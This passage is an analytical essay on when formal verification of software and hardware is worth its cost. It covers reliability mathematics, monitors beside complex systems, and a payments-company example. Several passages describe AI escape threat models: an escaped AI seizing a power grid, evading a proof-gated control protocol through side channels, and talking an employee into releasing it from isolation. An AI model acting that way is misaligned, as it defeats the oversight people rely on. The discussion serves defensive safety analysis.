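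In 2024, a cargo ship lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. How hard it is to prove that such a ship never loses power depends heavily on the choice of model. If the model is a circuit diagram, the proof may be trivial, because generators on circuit diagrams don't fail. If the model is basic physics, the proof is hopeless. Engineers have to choose a model in between and list the kinds of failure they want to allow for, and the proof won't cover any kind they leave out.

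Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general-purpose AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket. She can usually write it down as a program, but she can't write down how she recognizes her mother. AI developers could turn skills like steering a rocket into verified code, but they would still need neural networks for skills like recognizing people.

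### Why adversaries change the calculation

Omohundro agrees with many of Dickson's specific points but expects much more dangerous attackers. Testing finds the faults that ordinary use exposes, but a powerful AI could search for the rest. He thinks proofs of security against a defined class of attackers are the only practical protection.

This is a good argument, because an attacker makes the intended claim depend much more on the formal statement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an operating system has a flaw that breaks the isolation between programs. Without a determined attacker, the system might stay secure with probability 0.9 if it has no flaw and 0.8 if it has one. By the formula for the gain in P(C), a proof then raises the probability of security by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 0.08. If a capable AI attacks the system, the probability that a flawed system stays secure might fall to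 0.1, and the same proof would raise the probability of security by 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.64.

But a capable attacker will also look for ways around the proof. If that lowers the chance that a flawless system stays secure from 0.9 to 0.6, the gain falls to 0.40. That is still five times the gain without an attacker, although the system would be far from safe. Omohundro accepts that attackers may target a model's assumptions, for instance by tampering with how a steel beam is made so that engineers' usual formulas no longer apply. He wants formal models to cover such tampering too, which makes the world model larger and harder to check.

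Omohundro also says that critics have concentrated on the wrong examples, such as proving which DNA is harmless or searching a neural network for bad thoughts. He would start instead with mundane things such as software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and trustworthy records of a component's origin and maintenance.

These first steps mostly protect a system from attack, which is much easier than proving that it will never harm anything else. Engineers need a model of a database server to prove that it resists a certain kind of attack, but to prove that an AI agent will never damage anybody's server, they would need to model every server it might contact, including faults nobody has discovered. They can avoid this by cutting the agent off from the internet, but then it can't do much of the work people want from it.

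### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about this field, has largely given up on proving things about neural networks themselves. He regards the work of Gross and colleagues on compact proofs as close to a negative result, because the method would take far too much computation to apply to a modern language model. He also thinks a formal specification of human values would contain gaps that a powerful AI would exploit.

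Dougherty instead wants to verify the infrastructure around an AI. He compares security to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, where one slice may stop an attack that gets through another. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. It also doesn't stop side channels, such as leaks through timing. Even so, an AI that escaped from its developers would find it harder to take over a power grid whose software had no exploitable faults.

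He also favours a protocol in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. Amazon's checkpoint for agents is a similar but more modest idea, in which the agent doesn't have to prove anything. Dougherty expects that a sufficiently powerful AI could still escape through a side channel, so he sees the protocol as protection for a period when AI is very good at proofs but can still be stopped.

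Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than rely on several imperfect layers. Dougherty's position fits the evidence better, because most faults that affected users in closely examined verified systems were outside the proofs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly treats proof as one kind of evidence in a safety case, an organized argument that a system is safe enough to use. It says that such evidence should be judged partly by how closely the verified model matches the system as built.

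### A bet about a lock

One project that Omohundro and others have suggested is to build a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. A lock is simple enough to model, but it has the rough edges and loose parts of a physical object, so the project tests whether a proof can establish something useful about the world. In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds bet a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* $10,000 to $1,000 that the project would fail.

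Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design that rules out picking, along with at least three working copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and experts must be able to study it before they try to pick the lock. If such locks exist, the experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and the other side wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

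Ignoring that last possibility, the odds favour Hatfield-Dodds if he thinks the lock has less than a 1 in 11 chance of success, and favour his opponent if they think the chance is higher. So the opponent could accept the bet while expecting to lose it. Omohundro declined to bet because he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would.

If nobody builds the lock, we will learn very little about whether it is possible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that engineers could build it, and a 10% chance that anyone would do so in time if they could. If no lock appears, her 30% should fall only to about 28%. We would learn much more if an expert picked a verified lock, especially by exploiting something missing from the model, such as a part that bends slightly. If the lock survived, that would be good evidence that engineers can model a small mechanical device well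 enough for a proof to matter, but much weaker evidence about power grids or people.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

Most theorems about the impossibility of verifying AI safety adapt Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a perfect detector could correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever send a forbidden message. For any program P that sends no messages, someone could write a new program that runs P and sends the forbidden message if P stops. Applying the detector to the new program would reveal whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, so the perfect detector can't exist.

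This argument assumes that the detector must reach a correct verdict on every possible program. A gatekeeper can instead refuse any program without a valid proof. It will turn away some safe programs but won't let through one that violates the specification. Omohundro similarly points out that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify and don't have to verify arbitrary programs. This is why the proofs of seL4 and CompCert were possible despite Turing's theorem.

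The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A neural network takes a fixed number of steps to produce each piece of its output, so in principle a computer could settle any precise question about a single output by trying every input, though this would take far longer than the age of the universe. The serious obstacle for large networks is therefore not Turing's theorem but the amount of computation, which clever methods can sometimes reduce.

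A gatekeeper that rejects too many safe actions would still be useless. Critics of Omohundro's proposal expect that requiring a proof for every potentially dangerous action would prevent an AI from competing with unrestricted ones. No theorem determines how many useful actions a gatekeeper would have to refuse, so someone has to build one and count the refusals.

Some claims of impossibility rest on judgement instead of a theorem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) says that an AI system could not be proved safe even if it were, and quotes several experts who share that intuition. One of them, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro replies that experiments have confirmed the current theories at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less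 than 10. New physics is therefore unlikely to make a lock or a chip fail. Failures are much more likely to come from the approximations that engineers use to get from fundamental physics to a working device, and those approximations are easier to test.

### Which safety proofs would be informative?

The table grades five targets by how much a successful proof should change a reasonable person's belief in the intended claim.

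| Target | What a proof could state | Main doubt that would remain | How informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation software | A program can't reach anything outside its allotted space | Hardware faults and side channels | Very |
| Access control | The rules never permit a request that exceeds a stated limit | Ways around the checkpoint | Very, if there are many rules |
| Hardware | A chip's design meets its specification | Whether the chip matches the design and resists tampering | Very for the design, less for the chip |
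| Biological screening | The machine refuses every sequence that matches a list | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list | Fairly |
| A model's goals | Nothing close to the intended claim | Nearly all of it | Hardly at all |

Isolation software is the first priority for verification because there is good reason to doubt it, a single flaw can be enough for an attacker, and engineers can state exactly a claim close to the intended one. The seL4 team found many faults in a small operating-system kernel that was already in use, and most systems that isolate AI agents today depend on much more unverified code. A proof wouldn't prevent an agent from persuading an employee to let it out, so developers would still need other precautions.

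The value of formally verifying access control depends on the number of rules. The owner of a shop with three rules can probably see what they allow, so she would learn little from a proof. A large company may have thousands of rules written by people who have never met, so some are quite likely to combine in unexpected ways.

A proof about a chip's design can be very informative, since designs are complicated and a manufacturer can't easily fix a chip after selling it. A proof that a chip will shut down if somebody moves it to another country would be less informative, because that claim is about a physical chip whose owner may want to defeat the shutdown. The proof would have to assume that the owner can't alter the chip or feed it a false location, and those assumptions are the most doubtful part of the claim.

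Biological screening shows why the exact statement being proved matters. Software that compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences is an ordinary program, so engineers could prove that it never skips the comparison and that the machine makes nothing without its approval. That would be worth doing, because an attacker might look for a way around the check. It would not show that everything the machine makes is harmless, because the list may be incomplete. Biologists have to keep improving the list, and they can't use a proof about the software to find what is missing.

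A model's goals matter most, but they rank last as a target for proof because nobody knows how to write the statement to be proved. A faithful proof would be extremely valuable, since the doubt is large and the stakes are very high. Developers could prove something easier, such as that a filter always removes certain phrases from a model's replies. But that proof would hold whether the model's goals were good or bad, so an observer who gave a 30% chance that she would approve of those goals should still give 30% afterward.

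## How to choose what to verify

Few teams can verify everything they want to, so they need a way to compare possible proofs. The most developed method comes from safety engineering, where regulators ask for failure rates far too low to measure by testing.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of an aircraft type. Rushby calculates the allowable rate for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of about 10 million hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those hundred failures can occur at most about once in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

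Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so the test would still take 114 years with a thousand copies of the program running side by side. Even then, a program that failed twice as often as the rules allow would have a 14% chance of completing the test without a failure.

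Testing works for more modest targets. Suppose a program has to act only on certain occasions, called demands, such as when a reactor overheats. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, note that 4,602 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the program fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. This assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that the testers recognize every failure, and that they choose tests at random, with each kind of demand as likely as it is in real use. The same confidence in a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests, which is roughly the practical limit.

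For lower rates, standards prescribe more checking instead. DO-178B, the aircraft software standard in force when Rushby wrote in 2009, lists 65 objectives for software whose failure rate should be around 10⁻⁷ per hour and 66 for software that should reach 10⁻⁹. The extra objective is more thorough test coverage, and it is hard to see how that could make a program fail a hundred times less often. In 2000, Bev Littlewood of City University in London suggested that the extra checks raise the probability that the program never fails.

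### The probability of perfection

Littlewood calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. A program can meet its specification without being perfect, because the specification may be wrong. The chance that a program fails on a given demand splits into two parts:

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect)

The first part is zero, because a perfect program doesn't fail. In the second part, the chance that an imperfect program fails is at most 1. Therefore

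P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

An engineer who is 99.99% sure that a program is perfect can put its chance of failing at no more than 1 in 10,000, both on the next demand and over its whole life. But a program with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 10,000 demands. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives the need to assess whether software will run for its whole life without failing as one reason to consider the probability of perfection.

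### A simple monitor beside a complex system

The idea is most useful for systems with a backup. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software.

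Two ordinary systems can fail together far more often than the product of their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of those and on none of the rest. Each then fails on one demand in a thousand, and both fail together on one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their failure rates.

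Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple system is perfect, instead of how often it fails. They make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. The whole system then fails on a demand only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about it that doesn't vary from one demand to the next. For someone who already knows the main system's failure rate, learning that the backup is imperfect gives no further clue about whether the main system will fail this time. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

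P(system fails) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If both probabilities are 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸. The same reasoning applies to a monitor, a small program that watches a complex one and raises an alarm when it does something unsafe. Engineers can test the complex program enough to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and prove the monitor correct. Together, the two methods can establish 10⁻⁸, which neither could alone.

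However, both systems may depend on the same broken sensor or the same misunderstanding of what is dangerous. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for such shared causes. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the main system fails with probability 10⁻³ and the backup is imperfect with probability 10⁻², which gives a product of 10⁻⁵. Adding 10⁻⁵ for shared causes brings the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both systems' probabilities to 10⁻⁴ makes the product a thousand times smaller but only about halves the total. At that point, looking for shared causes would help more than improving the proof.

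Even without a shared fault, an assessor's beliefs about the two systems may be linked. If the main system fails a test, for instance, she may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this difficulty in a later paper on systems with a nearly perfect backup. Littlewood and Rushby report that she can "multiply the claims and add the doubts" whether or not her beliefs are linked. If she is 95% sure that the main system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that the backup's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% sure that the whole system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸.

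A monitor also has to check the right property. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had an independent low-fuel warning, but its designers had made another computer ignore it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

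In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were recovering from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had assumed that any such reading must be faulty, so the monitor checking the data triggered an automatic reset. The monitor did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would have succeeded.

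### Dividing up the doubt

To estimate how likely a verified program is to be perfect, Rushby considers three ways a proof can mislead. He leaves out mistakes in the basic requirements because they are not specific to formal verification. He suggests allowing a total probability of 10⁻⁴ for the three hazards, with about a tenth of it for the tool and the rest for the other two. The table splits the rest evenly between them.

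| Hazard | How to reduce it | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is wrong | Prove facts that should follow from it, and run it on examples | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The verification leaves something out | Test the finished program against the specification | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The tool accepts a false theorem | Use a verified kernel or several different checkers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The order fits the evidence from audits, but the first figure, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, looks very optimistic. It would mean that only about five in 100,000 statements prepared with the same care were wrong. Even Google DeepMind's expert-reviewed collection of conjectures has needed corrections to 3.8% of its statements. A small safety monitor is easier to describe than an open problem in mathematics, but nobody has a good enough record of writing correct statements to support the first figure. The 10⁻² in Littlewood and Rushby's example,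 which they chose to be very conservative, seems a safer starting point.

Leaving out the basic requirements when choosing what to verify is also risky. Rushby believes requirements are the main source of failures in safety-critical systems. A team that doubts its requirements should usually resolve those doubts before attempting a proof. Formal tools can help by searching a rough model of the system for situations nobody had thought about.

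Safety cases for advanced AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even in a safety case's lowest-level claims, especially those about the future. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only about 90% likely. Diverse arguments for the same conclusion may help.

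### Combining a proof with tests

Proofs and tests can support each other because they tend to go wrong for different reasons. A proof misleads if the specification is wrong, and a test misleads if the testers can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Littlewood and Wright model an expert who wants to know whether a system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In one of their examples, her doubt is 12% after either a successful proof or 4,602 successful tests, and 4.5% after both.

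If the two kinds of evidence were independent, multiplying the doubts would give a combined doubt of 1.4%. The actual improvement is smaller because a mistake in the specification can make the tests wrong too. A team can reduce this risk by having someone who has not read the formal specification decide what the tests should expect.

Adding a proof to successful tests can even lower confidence. The table gives another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, with 10,006 successful tests.

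| Evidence | Confidence that the system is good enough |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful proof | 96.59% |
| Successful tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

The proof raises the expert's doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%. She starts out thinking the program is probably good enough but has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a proof is very unlikely to succeed if the specification is right. Under the model's assumptions, a proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore about 118 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one, and her probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%. She thinks a wrong specification would probably have misled the testers too, so she also trusts the tests much less.

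Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such beliefs, and they chose some of their assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable. But the example gives a team good reason to be suspicious when a proof succeeds for a program that everyone expected to contain faults. The team should re-examine the specification before relying on the proof.

In this model, adding successful tests to a proof can't lower confidence that a program is perfect, because a perfect program passes every test, so the tests can rule out only imperfect ones.

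### A procedure

Most teams will never calculate a probability of perfection, but they can ask simpler versions of the same questions before they commit to a proof.

1. Write the claim in ordinary words and put the formal statement next to it. "No customer pays twice" is a claim, while "the program sends at most one payment for each order number" is a statement that someone could prove.
2. Write down the chance that the claim is false before anyone starts on the proof. Ask at least one person who has nothing to gain from its success.
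3. Name the decision that the result could change, such as whether to launch. If no result would change anything, choose another target.
4. Estimate how many of the likely faults would be missed by tests, review and automatic bug searches.
5. Judge how closely the statement matches the claim, using cheap checks such as making the statement wrong on purpose.
6. Price the work, including the time people will spend reviewing the specification and keeping the proof up to date.

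Suppose a company is about to launch a payments service and is considering four proofs. It can rank them by

value = chance the claim is false × loss if it is false × share missed by tests − cost

This is the value of a perfect check to someone who would launch without one, reduced to allow for the faults that tests would catch. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Claim | Chance false | Loss | Missed by tests | Cost of proof | Value |
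|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer pays twice | 0.15 | £400,000 | 0.7 | £8,000 | £34,000 |
| No customer can see another's account | 0.05 | £1,000,000 | 0.5 | £4,000 | £21,000 |
| No file can crash or take over the parser | 0.10 | £200,000 | 0.4 | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| The library's sorting program is correct | 0.001 | £100,000 | 0.2 | £500 | −£480 |

The proof about double payments comes first, even though it costs the most, because the company has real doubts about the claim and tests would miss most of the faults. Double payments often depend on a rare sequence of events, such as a connection failing just after the bank has accepted a payment. The proof about sorting is the only one not worth buying, although it costs the least and would probably be the easiest to finish.

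These values assume that the company fixes every fault the proof exposes and that each statement is faithful. Suppose a customer who presses "pay" twice can get two order numbers, and such cases account for half the risk of double payment. A proof about order numbers would prevent only half the expected loss. Its value would fall to £13,000, and protecting customers' accounts would become the better choice. Rewriting the statement to cover both cases might take an afternoon and would restore the lost £21,000.

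#### How far the order depends on the guesses

The company could easily be wrong about the chance that each claim is false. The table shows the values if all these chances are lower than the company thought, and then if proofs also become ten times cheaper.

| Claim | Half the chance | A fifth of the chance | A fifth of the chance, a tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment | £13,000 | £400 | £7,600 |
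| Customers' accounts | £8,500 | £1,000 | £4,600 |
| Parser | £1,000 | −£1,400 | £1,300 |
| Sorting | −£490 | −£496 | −£46 |

Halving every chance leaves the order unchanged, but if only the first estimate is twice too high, its value falls to £13,000 and customers' accounts move to the top. Customers' accounts also come first if all the estimates are five times too high, and the parser is then no longer worth verifying. Cheaper proofs reverse both changes, but the sorting proof isn't worth buying even at a tenth of the cost.

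The sorting proof would break even at its original cost if the chance of a fault were 2.5%. After the discovery of the TimSort bug, that figure no longer seems absurd for an unverified library. But only a specially arranged list triggered the bug, so a payments company might also have to lower its estimate of the loss. The library's maintainers have a much better case for a proof, because a fault could affect everyone who uses their code.

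A company can pay for a proof in stages. Suppose that for £1,000 it could write a specification for the parser and test the code against it, and that this would find half the faults the proof would. Using the halved chances, this first step prevents an average loss of £2,000, so it is clearly worth taking. Finishing the proof would cost another £2,000 and prevent another £2,000 of average loss, so the company could reasonably stop after the first step.

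It could also verify a smaller target, such as a short monitor that refuses any second payment for the same purchase, instead of the entire payment program. If the main program tries to pay twice in one purchase out of 10,000, and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that a given purchase leads to a double payment is at most one in a million, plus the chance that a shared cause makes both fail. Such a cause would be easy to introduce. For example, if the monitor relies on the main program to identify the purchase, one mistake could make both fail. The monitor could also block a customer who wants to buy the same thing twice, so the specification has to cover false alarms as well.

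### What practitioners advise

Nethermind, a company that builds proofs for blockchain systems, gives similar advice in *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*, where it acknowledges its commercial interest. It concludes that for most software, proving correctness costs more than living with the uncertainty. It makes the strongest case for verifying small components that many other systems rely on, such as cryptographic routines and the programs that check other programs' proofs. In the ranking above, these components would have high losses and moderate costs.

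Nethermind's experience also supports starting with the specification. While writing down what a financial program was supposed to do, and before trying to prove anything, its engineers found a rounding error and a safety lock that could shut out a legitimate user.

Its figures on spending are less convincing. It estimates that code faults caused $500–700 million of blockchain losses in 2025, while the industry almost certainly spends less than $100 million a year on formal verification. Those totals don't show how much loss the next $10 million of proofs would prevent. In November 2025, attackers took about $128 million from Balancer, a trading system that its developers had formally verified in part. To justify more spending, the industry would need to estimate how many of the remaining faults are in code that somebody could realistically specify and prove.

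Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that attackers can use similar models and need only one bug, so defenders should prove that memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries work as intended. These are good targets, but Mozilla's results also suggest that AI searches can now find many bugs that once required a proof to find. Before a team starts a proof, it should run such a search and then lower its estimate of what less demanding checks would miss.

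*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that people who fund security work choose widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, such as the database SQLite and the file-transfer library libcurl. It cites limited evidence that the work grows with the square of a program's size, so if 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000. It estimated that AI would probably make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years. AI has already exceeded that estimate for some properties, as shown by Claude's proofs that compiled libraries do not crash. A strict size limit is therefore less useful than it was, though full correctness is still much harder to specify than the absence of crashes.

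Its advice to plan for adoption has held up better. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections, but few people use it because developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch from the unverified OpenSSL. If only 2% of users switch to a verified library, the proof prevents at most about 2% of the losses it would prevent if everyone switched. Proving properties of the software people already use avoids this problem.

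Funders should also count the loss to everyone who uses the code, not just the loss to its maintainers. If a fault in a free library would do £10 million of harm, almost none of that harm may fall on the volunteers who maintain the library. They could reasonably decide not to pay £50,000 for a proof that would be well worth the price to their users as a group.

### Are the priors only guesses?

One objection to this procedure is that it multiplies several guesses and produces a number that looks precise. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives examples of problems with both numerical and verbal estimates. Before the 1986 Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about how the shuttle's rocket seals would perform in cold weather. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted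 a "fair chance" of success differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure.

Once they have checked that an argument is sound, Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities mainly to compare options and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. The payments company needs only that comparison. Whether the proof about double payments is worth £34,000 or £13,000 matters little if the company would buy it either way. If a small change in one guess would reverse the decision, the company knows which guess to examine more carefully.

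It can also base a guess on the operating experience of similar earlier systems, as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes. If three of 20 comparable payment services once charged somebody twice, 15% is a sensible first estimate. When there have been no faults, a simple rule is to add one fault and two systems to the count, so 18 clean systems give 1/20, or 5%. By this rule, a company would need almost 1,000 clean systems to justify an estimate of 0.1%. Few teams have that many, so most should be wary of very low estimates.

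Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011) that uncertainty about safety claims is inevitable and that expert judgement will continue to play an important part. A team that refuses to write down a prior still relies on one when it chooses what to verify, and leaving it unwritten makes it harder to notice later that the prior was wrong.

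### Proofs that surprise nobody

A proof can also be useful even when everyone expects it to succeed, because programs change and a computer can check the same property again after every change. Rushby calls automated formal methods "a reusable asset" because they can check a specification as thoroughly years later as on the day it was written.

This benefit can be large. Suppose the payments company makes 60 changes over three years to the code that separates customers' accounts, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the separation. The chance that at least one does is about 6%, compared with a 5% chance that the code was faulty to begin with. Rechecking the proof after every change would prevent an average loss of about £29,000, compared with £25,000 for the original check. But if updating the proof costs £300 per change, or £18,000 in total, the net benefit is only about £11,000. For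 a sorting program that nobody has edited in years, rechecking has almost no benefit.

Proofs can also give developers the confidence to try optimizations they would otherwise consider too risky, which *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports happened at Amazon. A company that processes millions of payments an hour might save more from one such optimization than it spent on the proof. The estimate can include these savings too, as long as someone names the change they would make.

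Deterrence is harder to measure. An attacker who learns that a company has verified its account separation may give up, or may try to steal an employee's password instead. In that case, the company gains only if the second attack is less likely to succeed or does less damage. Nethermind attributes about 80% of blockchain losses in 2025 to causes such as stolen keys and tricked staff, so attackers evidently have other options. A proof is also unlikely to deter attackers who see signs that the verification is for show, such as a security claim much broader than the theorem.
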